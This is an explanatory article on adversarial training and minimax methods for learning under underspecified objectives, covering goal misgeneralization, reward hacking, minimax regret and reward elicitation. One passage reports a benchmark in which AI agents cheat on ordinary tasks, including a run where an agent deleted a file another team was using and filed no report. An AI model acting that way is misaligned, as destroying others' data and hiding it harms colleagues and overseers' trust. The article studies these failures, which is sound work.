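# Adversarial training and minimax methods for learning under underspecified objectives

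## What is an underspecified objective, and what can an adversary add?

Designers give machine learning systems their goals indirectly, by writing a reward function, collecting examples or paying people to rate answers. A training algorithm then adjusts the system until it scores well. An objective is underspecified when the reward function, examples or ratings leave open which of several goals the designer intends. A system that pursues any one of these goals will do about equally well in training, and the difference shows only later. Adversarial training and minimax methods are one response to this problem. They add a second player, the adversary, which searches for the reward function, situation or input on which the learner does worst, so that the learner has to improve there. The mathematics predates machine learning and comes from game theory and mid-twentieth-century statistical decision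 theory.

Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers for every parcel they mark as delivered. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, each payment is a *reward* and the day's total is the *return*. The driver's *policy* is the rule for choosing what to do at each door, such as ringing and waiting, leaving the parcel on the step, or driving on. The firm's *true goal* is that parcels reach the people who ordered them. "Mark parcels as delivered" is a *proxy goal*, a reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most situations but not all. The two goals coincide when customers are at home, but when nobody answers and it is raining, a driver can still collect the payment by leaving the parcel outside to get soaked.

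*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler example, a mouse in a maze. The mouse is a learning program that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in almost every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. The true goal is to go to the cheese, and the proxy is to go to the corner. A mouse that has learned the proxy looks perfectly trained until someone puts the cheese elsewhere, and then it runs to the empty corner as skilfully as before. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the learner stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

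The same paper gives the definitions in exact form. One fully specified maze is a *level*, written θ. The expected return of a policy π in that level, under a reward function R, is

$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step t, $a_t$ is the action taken there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, cheese worth one point counts for 0.90 if the mouse gets it ten steps in and 0.61 if it takes fifty, so quick routes beat slow ones.

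A level is *distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal is suboptimal for the true goal. One such policy is enough, because other corner-seeking mice may find the cheese by luck. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and only one crosses the cheese, some corner-seekers will eat it and others will not. In a level that is not distinguishing, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, so training there cannot discourage pursuit of the proxy.

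### Where the goal stays open

Sometimes the designer knows only part of the reward function. The courier firm wants speed and intact goods, but it hasn't specified how many broken vases it would accept to save an hour. Many weightings of these two goals fit its instructions. The firm may be able to list the plausible ones, which is useful even though it can't say which is right.

In the maze, the reward function is complete and correct, and the problem is the training situations. Suppose the cheese is worth one point, ignoring discounting, and is outside the corner in one maze out of a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999 points out of a possible 1. Training on real problems stops well short of perfection, and a process that accepts any score within one per cent of the best does not favour a mouse that seeks the cheese over one that runs to the corner.

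Most tasks used to train language models have no formula for the right score, so developers score the answers with a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements. For the courier firm, this would be a program that checks photographs of doorsteps. If the program passes a photograph of the neighbour's doorstep, a driver can learn that too. Scoring highly on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true goal is called *reward hacking*, and more training does not fix it while the reward model keeps making the same mistake.

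These problems can occur together. Moving the cheese helps train the mouse only if the reward moves with it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the rare distinguishing levels, but they add that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

The most capable systems still have this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, includes a test that gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the technology reporter Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent tasked with freeing up space in a shared build cache did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another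 team was still using, and filed no report. The error margins make the ranking of models with similar rates uncertain, but they don't account for a gap of sixty points. The rates also don't show why agents cheat. An agent may cheat because training left the designer's intent ambiguous, or it may represent the intended goal well enough and pursue the score anyway.

### A game between learner and adversary

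In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) built on John von Neumann's theory of games to show that decisions under uncertainty can take this form even without a real opponent. In one of Wald's examples, a factory lot contains an unknown share of defective units. An inspector who can test only a sample has to accept or reject the whole lot, knowing only that the true share belongs to some set of possible values. A cautious inspector can plan as if an opponent will choose the true share from that set.

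The class is often called the *uncertainty set*. Wald treats it as given in the statement of the problem. When the objective is underspecified, somebody therefore has to supply the list of goals or situations, and the adversary can pick only from that list.

Machine learning researchers build an adversary that, in each round, searches the uncertainty set for a case in which the learner's current policy does badly. The learner then trains on that case. What the adversary can vary depends on which part of the objective is underspecified. If the designer knows only part of the reward function, the adversary picks among candidate reward functions. If the training situations don't distinguish between two goals, it picks the levels the learner trains on. If the judge is fallible, it looks for inputs or answers that the judge evaluates incorrectly.

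In the maze example, ordinary training samples mazes at random, and only one in a thousand has the cheese outside the corner. An adversary that has found the agent's habit of running to the corner can present such mazes every time, so that the habit no longer earns the agent a reward.

Training against an adversary can also go in cycles. If the adversary always moves the cheese to the bottom right, the mouse may learn to run to the bottom right. The adversary then moves the cheese again, and the mouse still hasn't learned to look for it. In game theory, this problem is addressed by letting the players randomise. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a pair of random strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the formal game of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the adversary therefore chooses a probability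 distribution over levels, which can keep the cheese moving. Training may still fail to find a stable pair of strategies, even when one exists.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

We have not yet defined "does badly" precisely, and the adversary needs a precise score to optimize. In the courier example, the customer wants either speed (goal 1) or unbroken goods (goal 2). Policy A throws parcels over the gate. Policy B works fast but takes some care with fragile boxes. Policy C rings every bell and waits. The returns below are invented, and the expected values assume an 80% chance that goal 1 is the true one.

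| Policy | Return, goal 1 | Return, goal 2 | Expected value | Worst return | Regret, goal 1 | Regret, goal 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | **3** | 7 | 0 | 7 |

*Expected value* weights each return by its probability. Policy A gets 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, policy B gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and policy C gets 3 whatever the odds. A firm that follows this rule chooses policy A and throws parcels over gates.

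*Maximin*, the rule associated with Wald, ignores the odds and picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. The worst-case returns for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, so the rule picks C. In the game, the adversary responds to A or B by choosing goal 2, but it has no damaging response to C.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, starts from a different quantity. The *regret* of a policy is the return of the best policy for the case at hand minus the return of the policy under judgement:

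$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Under goal 1 the best available return is 10, so the regrets of A, B and C are 0, 2 and 7. Under goal 2 the best return is only 3, and the regrets are 3, 2 and 0. The rule picks B because its largest regret is the smallest of the three. Under either goal, B earns at most 2 points less than the firm could have earned had it known which goal the customer wanted.

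The three rules are all defensible, but each picks a different courier. How much this matters depends on how far the firm can trust its 80% estimate. If the estimate is right, caution lowers the average score: B averages 1.4 points less than A, and C averages 5 less. But if the managers cannot agree on the odds and the designer has to make them up, the made-up odds largely determine the policy. Expected value favours A when goal 1 has more than a one-in-three chance, C when it has less than a two-in-seven chance, and B only in between, from about 29% to 33%.

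An adversary makes that choice instead of the designer. When the adversary's payoff is the policy's regret, its best strategy is to set the probability of goal 1 within the same narrow band. At 30%, for instance, the average regrets of A, B and C are 2.1, 2.0 and 2.1, and no policy can average below 2. Minimax regret therefore amounts to optimizing expected value under probabilities that the adversary chooses.

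When an objective is underspecified, we often have no reliable probabilities for what the designer meant, because there is no long run of similar cases in which to count how often a designer who said one thing meant another. Frequencies can mislead even where they exist. The cheese may really be in the corner in 99.9% of training mazes, but that gives no information about the mazes the mouse will meet after release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this shift from training, where distinguishing levels are rare, to use, where they are common.

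Minimizing worst-case regret has an advantage over maximizing worst-case return when an adversary chooses the levels. If the cheese is behind a solid wall, every mouse earns nothing. An adversary that aims for low returns can keep presenting that maze, and the mouse learns nothing from it. An adversary that aims for high regret gains nothing by choosing the maze, because even the best possible mouse fails there and the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest worst-case return can leave goal misgeneralization in place when some levels offer little return to any policy.

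Minimax regret can also behave oddly, because adding a policy can change the rule's choice even when the new policy is not chosen. If the courier firm gains a policy D that earns 0 under goal 1 and 10 under goal 2, the best return under goal 2 becomes 10. The largest regrets of A, B, C and D are then 10, 9, 7 and 10, so the rule switches from B to C.

Both cautious rules also depend on how the designer scales one goal relative to another. If the designer measures goal 2 in units a tenth the size, B earns 10 and C earns 30 under it, and the two rules swap answers even though the deliveries are the same. Maximin now picks B, with a worst return of 8, and minimax regret picks C, with a largest regret of 7. This is a serious problem when the adversary chooses among reward functions, because there is no natural exchange rate between a point of speed and a point of care. It does not arise when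 the adversary varies only the levels and a single reward function applies to all of them.

Computing regret also requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which nobody knows in an environment complicated enough to need training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposes training a second learner in the same levels and estimating regret by subtracting the first learner's average score from the second learner's best score.

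## How is this related to ordinary adversarial training?

Ordinary adversarial training began with image classifiers. A small change to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, even when a person would hardly notice the difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. Its score fell to 6.4% once an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 0.3 of the range between black and white. They wrote the defence as a single formula, which many later methods take as their starting point:

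$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and w stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The adversary adds a perturbation δ from a set S of allowed changes. The loss L is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For each image, the adversary finds the allowed change that maximizes the loss, and the learner then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these losses.

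S is an uncertainty set in the sense of the previous section, but the formula uses the worst case only for the changes to each image. It then averages over images, so rare images still have little effect on the result. In the maze example, the cheese would still be in the corner in 999 of every thousand mazes after tiny changes to all of them.

In a single training step on colour photographs, the program takes a photograph of a frog, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and adds a little random noise. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel two units in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel more than eight units from its original value to that limit. After seven such moves, it adjusts w to lower the loss on the altered photograph, which is still labelled "frog".

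The search for adversarial perturbations during training needs to be thorough. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large one-step perturbations learned to handle only that narrow set of images and had no resistance to a longer search. Their own network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. By 2023, the best networks classified about 71% correctly under stronger attacks with the same limit on perturbation size.

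If the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack can succeed. But a gradient-based search may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar losses every time, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the search works.

Updating w at the worst perturbation found can also raise the worst-case loss. In a seminar talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives a counterexample in which the loss is w × δ and δ lies between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is the absolute value of w, which is lowest at w = 0, where every δ is equally bad. If the program picks δ = 1 there, the loss it minimizes is w, so it pushes w below zero and the worst-case loss rises. Cevher reports that image classifiers typically have several near-equal worst perturbations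 too.

### Who knows the right answer?

The formula keeps the label y fixed when the adversary changes x. This is correct only while S is small enough that a frog is still a frog after any allowed perturbation. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier can get that picture right, and "frog" is no longer a sensible label. Designers use their own knowledge of which changes preserve the correct label when they choose S.

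Knowing which features are irrelevant can settle some underspecified objectives. Suppose every dog photograph in a training set, and no other, carries a faint artefact from the software that prepared it. "Contains a dog" and "contains the artefact" then fit the labels equally well. An adversary that removes the artefact but leaves the dog visible makes the artefact useless to the network. The designer only has to know that the artefact is irrelevant.

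Ordinary adversarial training scores the learner against known labels, but an underspecified goal doesn't provide labels for the cases that the adversary finds. In the courier firm's case, an adversary may discover that drivers do badly when nobody answers and it is raining, but someone still has to say what the driver should have done. Perhaps the driver should have left the parcel with a neighbour or taken it back to the depot, but the goal "mark parcels as delivered" doesn't settle which.

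### From pixels to reward functions

Adversaries can control more than pixels. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots, whose mass and friction never quite match those of a real machine. They treated these mismatches as extra forces and trained a second network, the adversary, to apply them, for instance by pushing the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. The adversary lost whatever reward the robot earned. The researchers alternated between training the robot with the adversary frozen and training the adversary with the robot frozen.

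Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five tasks. On four of them, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training even with no disturbance at test time, and on the easy fifth task the methods tied. The best single policies were closer. Adversarial training scored 5,854 against 5,418 on the two-legged walker, but 3,590 against 3,614 on the hopper. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the experimenters changed the robots' mass or friction. A cap on the adversary's forces serves the same purpose as S, since an adversary with unlimited strength could always knock the robot over.

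All of this makes a robot steadier in pursuing a goal it already has. The reward function is the same whichever way the adversary pushes. An adversary that chooses levels or reward functions, like those in the previous section, can also change which goal the learner acquires.

| The adversary controls | The designer must know | Guarantee if training solves the game exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an input | The correct label, which no allowed change may alter | The lowest possible average of the worst-case losses |
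| Forces on a robot | The reward function and a limit on the forces | The highest possible worst-case return within that limit |
| The level, with regret as the score | A reward function that is right in every level | The smallest possible maximum regret over those levels |
| The reward function | A list that includes the true goal | A return under the true goal no lower than the worst return on the list |

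The guarantee in the bottom row is nearly worthless if the list includes a goal under which every policy earns almost nothing, because the worst return will then be close to zero whatever the learner does.

### When does the order of play matter?

In the classifier formula, the learner commits first and the adversary replies. The game of matching pennies helps show whether this puts the learner at a disadvantage. Two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin. Even wins a point from Odd if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A mouse that has time to search only one of two corners is in Even's position against an adversary that hides the cheese.

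If Even has to show a coin first, Odd always wins, and if Odd shows first, Even always wins. The order is everything. But suppose that Even commits only to a probability p of playing heads, and Odd knows p but not how the coin will fall. Odd's best reply then holds Even to an average of −|2p − 1|, which is zero when p is one half. Odd can do the same, so the game is worth zero whoever commits first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes this equality for every finite two-player zero-sum game:

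$$\max_{p}\min_{q}u(p,q)=\min_{q}\max_{p}u(p,q)$$

where u is Even's average payoff, and p and q are the two players' random strategies. A player who randomises well loses nothing by revealing the strategy in advance. A player who cannot randomise may lose a great deal, which is why the solution of such a game may need a randomised policy.

Later versions of the theorem cover games with infinitely many moves, provided the loss is convex in the learner's choice (curving upwards, like a bowl) and concave in the adversary's (curving downwards). Suppose that a learner picks a number y and an adversary a number x, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (x − y)². A learner who moves second copies x and loses nothing. A learner who moves first can do no better than y = ½, which limits the loss to ¼. The order matters because the loss curves upwards in x, where the theorem requires it to curve downwards.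 If the adversary may choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, the learner loses ¼ on average in either order.

Neural networks violate both conditions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, because the loss is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the perturbation. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker have no equilibrium if the attacker faces even a small penalty for altering images. The attacker moves only those images that lie close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The classifier's best response is to reverse its answers there, which changes the attacker's best response.

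Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that, for a wide class of bounded losses, the order of play no longer matters if the defender can randomise over whole classifiers. In their small example, an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input, but choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error to three quarters. However, a classifier that gives every input the same answer gets only half the cases wrong without any randomness, so the example does not show that the best defence requires mixing.

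### Cycling and averaging

If Even and Odd each reply only to the other's last move, they can cycle like the mouse and the adversary that moves the cheese. From heads–heads, Odd switches to tails, Even follows to tails, Odd switches back to heads, and Even follows again, returning them to heads–heads. The cycle never ends, even though each move is the best reply to the other player's last move. Alternating training like that of Pinto and colleagues carries the same risk, though each of their players takes a limited number of training steps instead of making a perfect reply.

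In this cycle both players show heads half of the time, which is the equilibrium mixture only by coincidence. If a match on heads earns Even three points instead of one, the cycle is unchanged, but at equilibrium both players show heads one third of the time. With that mixture Even can guarantee an average of one third of a point, compared with zero for showing heads half of the time.

In *fictitious play*, a method from 1951, each player responds to the frequencies of all the opponent's past moves rather than just the last move, so each new move has less influence as the game goes on. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies of the players' own moves approach an equilibrium, which in this game means playing heads a third of the time.

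*Multiplicative weights* changes strategies more smoothly. A player keeps a weight for each move and plays each move with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies every weight by a factor that is larger the better that move would have done in that round. With n moves and T rounds, the player's average payoff falls short of the best single move in hindsight by at most the order of √(ln n / T), so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts this limit to a tenth. If both players' shortfalls are below Δ, neither can gain more than 2Δ by departing from the pair of average strategies, so the averages form an approximate equilibrium. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used an algorithm of this family to give a simple proof of the minimax theorem. The same idea can handle a list of possible reward functions.

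However, only the players' average strategies converge. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, showed that under continuous-time versions of multiplicative weights and related methods, the players' current strategies in games like matching pennies keep returning close to where they started, indefinitely. A designer who deploys the latest policy therefore gets an arbitrary point on the cycle, whereas the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the entire training history. Even that guarantee can fail if the game changes during training. Fiez et al. (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, showed that the averages may not converge when the payoffs vary periodically, even if the equilibrium stays fixed.

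Averaging is also awkward in practice for neural networks. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so the designer has to store many past networks and choose among them at random. Fictitious play also requires a best reply, which no training run is guaranteed to find.

### Should the two players have opposite goals?

A classifier should make few errors, but the error on each example is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient. The learner and the adversary therefore usually both work with a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this loss suits the learner but misleads the adversary. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the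 error, so the learner limits errors by reducing it, but the adversary can increase it without causing any errors.

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that leaves the answer correct over one that makes it wrong. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the adversary has two possible perturbations. After the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each, so the answer is still correct but the loss is 2.21. After the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71.

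Robey and colleagues give the adversary a different objective, the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score. This margin is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher. For each wrong class, their method searches for the perturbation that makes the margin largest, then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin overall. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The minimax theorem does not cover such games, but the method does not need it because the learner always moves first and the adversary responds.

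In their experiments, the new method improved stability more than peak robustness. Under a ten-move attack, a conventionally trained network fell from 46.7% accuracy at its best point in training to 39.9% at the end, while a network trained with the new method went from 45.7% to 45.4%. Conventional training therefore does as well if it is stopped at the right moment. The new attack also needs nine searches per image with ten classes, and 999 with a thousand. The argument reappears in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and some methods for training language models also give the attacker and defender different objectives.

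The criticism applies beyond classifiers, because an adversary trained on a substitute score also has a proxy goal. For example, suppose we estimate regret as a second learner's best score minus the first learner's average. In a level where every policy scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true regret is zero. But after ten attempts, the second learner's best score is almost certainly 1 and the first learner's average is about 0.5, so the estimated regret is about 0.5. An adversary rewarded for this estimate will keep choosing that level, even though nobody can learn anything from it.

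## Can an agent act well when its reward function is only partly known?

A designer who cannot write down the whole reward function may still know a good deal about it. The courier firm, for example, knows that it should reward drivers for both speed and intact goods. In the 2000s, researchers developed two classic methods for this situation, both of which let an adversary choose the reward function. In the first, an agent watches an expert and learns to do at least as well under every reward function that fits what the designer knows. In the second, a program finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret and asks the user questions until that regret is low enough.

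### Doing at least as well as an expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume the reward is a weighted sum of features the designer can list. Each state s has k feature values φ(s), all between −1 and 1, and its true reward is w*·φ(s). The weights w* are unknown, except that they are nonnegative and sum to one. The designer therefore must know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how good or bad.

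Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted totals:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad V(\pi)=w^*\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The learner estimates the expert's totals, μ_E, by averaging over demonstrations. It then picks a policy ψ, which may be a random mixture of policies, and the adversary picks the weights that make ψ look worst beside the expert. The value of this game is

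$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This is the largest lead over the expert that the learner can guarantee without knowing the weights.

The game's value cannot be negative. By von Neumann's theorem, it stays the same if the adversary has to announce its weights first. The learner then knows the reward function and can use the best policy for it. The expert can't beat that policy, so the learner's lead is at least zero whatever the weights are.

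We can treat the three couriers' two returns from the first section as totals for two features, speed and care. Suppose an experienced driver scores 4.5 for speed and 1 for care.

| Policy | Speed | Care | Lead in speed | Lead in care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 | −1 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 2 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The adversary can hold A to −1, B to 0 and C to −1.5 by putting all the weight on each one's weaker feature. A courier who tosses a coin each morning between B and C leads the expert by an average of one point on both features, so the weights don't change the lead. No mixture can guarantee more, because if the adversary puts two sevenths of the weight on speed, B and C each lead by 1 and A by only 6/7. The value of the game is therefore 1.

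The guarantee applies to the average over many days. On any day when the coin picks C, the courier is slower than the expert.

### The algorithm, step by step

The number of possible policies is astronomical even in small environments, so a computer cannot write the game out as a table. Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights for the adversary, which needs only one weight per feature:

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
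2. Divide the weights by their sum to get w, and treat w·φ(s) as the reward function.
3. Find a policy that is best, or nearly best, for that reward function. This is an ordinary planning problem.
4. Calculate the policy's feature totals μ.
5. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power G_i, where G_i = ((1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_{E,i}) + 2)/4.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds. The result is a policy that picks one of the T policies at random at the start and follows it throughout.

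The number β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is slightly below 1, and G_i rescales the learner's lead on feature i to lie between 0 and 1. The larger the lead, the more that feature's weight shrinks, so the reward function shifts towards the features on which the learner is behind.

In the courier example, speed and care start with equal weight. Policy A returns 5, B 4.5 and C 3, so the learner picks A. Policy A does better than the expert on speed but worse on care, so weight shifts from speed to care. Once speed has less than a third of the weight, B becomes the best policy, and below two sevenths C does. Policy C does worse than the expert on speed, so the weight on speed rises again. That weight ends up hovering around two sevenths, and over many rounds the chosen policies average out to the coin toss between B and C.

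Syed and Schapire prove that the final policy's return is at least the expert's return plus v*, minus an error that shrinks as the number of rounds and demonstrations grows. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from ten features to a thousand only triples it. For an earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, the same increase in features multiplies the corresponding bound by 300.

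The bounds are still large in absolute terms. With three features and an allowed error of a tenth of the highest possible return, they come to about 4,450 rounds and, for 95% confidence, about 8,600 demonstrations. These numbers are enough even in the worst case, so a real problem may need far fewer.

### Why the learner can beat the expert

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is designed to match the expert's feature totals. A learner that succeeds does almost as well as the expert whatever the weights are, so if the expert performs poorly, the learner does too. Syed and Schapire's learner can do better than the expert because the designer has specified whether more or less of each feature is good. A policy that beats the expert on every feature is better under any weights the adversary may choose.

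If designers aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. The adversary can then penalise any departure from the expert's totals, in either direction, so the value of the game is zero and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

The method also works without an expert. The learner sets μ_E to zero and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over all possible weights, which is the maximin rule.

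Syed and Schapire tested this in a toy simulator of a car driving through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored other cars. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
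| Fast | Demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Imitating learner | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Game-playing learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Imitating learner | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Game-playing learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game-playing learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, the game-playing learner drove more safely after watching the worse driver. The fast demonstrator was already at top speed, so no learner could outperform it if the adversary put all the weight on speed. The value of that game is therefore zero, and the theory did not guarantee any improvement. Collisions still halved, because most weightings that the algorithm tries also give some weight to avoiding them. But the learner had to drive fast to match the reckless demonstrator's speed, and it still hit another car every two seconds.

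The result without a demonstrator depends on how the designers scaled the features. Avoiding a collision and staying on the road each scored ½, while speed scored ½, ¾ or 1. Because speed never scored below the two safety features, the adversary could not gain by putting weight on it. The designers had in effect put safety first when they chose the units. A slow car that never crashed would have had the same worst-case score as the medium-speed one.

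The guarantee also depends on the list of features being complete. If the best weighting of the listed features differs from the true reward by up to ε in some states, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a highest possible return of 100, an error of 0.01 can reduce the return by up to 2 points. An error of 0.5, which could come from leaving out an important feature, can reduce it by up to 100 points, which leaves no guarantee.

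### Minimising regret under linear constraints

Often an agent has no expert to watch but has a user who can answer questions. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) start from a set R of possible reward functions for a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. R contains every reward function that satisfies certain linear constraints, for example that breaking a vase reduces the reward by between 5 and 20 points.

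They describe a policy by a vector f, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If r lists the reward for each state and action, the return is simply r·f. The minimax regret is then

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in R}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big),$$

where g is the policy that the adversary holds up for comparison. If the answer is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward function in R.

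A direct calculation would need a constraint for each of the infinitely many pairs of reward function and rival policy. Regan and Boutilier therefore alternate between two smaller problems. The *master problem* finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over a short list of these pairs. The adversary then searches all of R for the pair that gives this policy its largest regret. If that regret is higher than the maximum found in the master problem, the program adds the pair to the list and solves the master problem again. If the two values are equal, no pair gives the policy more regret, so the policy is optimal.

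In the courier example, let w be the unknown weight on speed, from 0 to 1, and 1 − w the weight on care. The returns of A, B and C are then 10w, 1 + 7w and 3.

Suppose the list is empty and the master problem happens to return A. The adversary sets w = 0, where C earns 3 and A earns nothing, so A's regret is 3. With that pair on the list, the master problem returns C, which has no regret against it. The adversary replies with w = 1, where A earns 10 and C earns 3, so C's regret is 7. With both pairs on the list, the master problem returns B, whose regret is 2 against each. The adversary can't find a weight that gives B a regret above 2, so the process stops after three rounds.

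The early rounds close most of the gap between the two numbers, so a designer who can accept a slightly worse policy can stop sooner.

### Choosing the next question

If a worst-case regret of 2 is too high, the firm can ask the customer for more information. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the range still possible. Because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, the program can rephrase the question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

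In the courier example, the first question is whether speed deserves at least half the weight. If the answer is yes, A is the best policy for every weight from 0.5 to 1, so the regret falls to zero even though the firm still doesn't know the exact weight. If the answer is no, the best choice is a mixture of B and C, with a worst-case regret of 8/7, or about 1.14.

The firm can then ask whether speed deserves at least a quarter of the weight. If the answer is no again, C is the best policy for every remaining weight and has no regret. If the answer is yes, the weight is between a quarter and a half, and a mixture of A and B has a regret of at most a third of a point. The two answers therefore reduce the worst-case regret from 2 points to either a third of a point or zero.

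With many unknown rewards, the program must also choose which one to ask about. The simplest rule picks the reward with the widest remaining range. Regan and Boutilier propose a better rule, *current solution*, which multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy or the adversary's policy collects that reward. If neither policy ever takes a parcel by ferry, the value of ferry trips cannot affect the current regret, however uncertain that value is.

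They tested the rules on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. With the current solution rule, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and used the remaining questions largely to prove that the policy was good. When it finished, about 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The widest-range rule removed far more uncertainty, leaving under 16%, but reduced regret more slowly.

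A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. A server has to run a heavy simulation to answer each question. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, and the program had asked about only 12% of the combinations. When the program used maximin instead of regret to choose both policies and questions, it asked about 68% of the combinations and still did worse. Maximin concentrates on reward functions under which every policy does badly, and learning more about those may not change the decision.

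A computer that knew the true reward function exactly answered all of these questions. Human users contradict themselves and change their minds. Regan and Boutilier can handle an answer of "I'm not sure" by assuming that the reward is close to the number in the question, but they leave wrong answers to future work. One wrong answer can exclude the true reward function from R, and the guarantee then no longer applies to it.

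### Why regret is harder to compute than worst-case return

Xu and Mannor (2009) prove in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that finding the minimax-regret policy under unknown rewards is NP-hard. No algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also give algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions.

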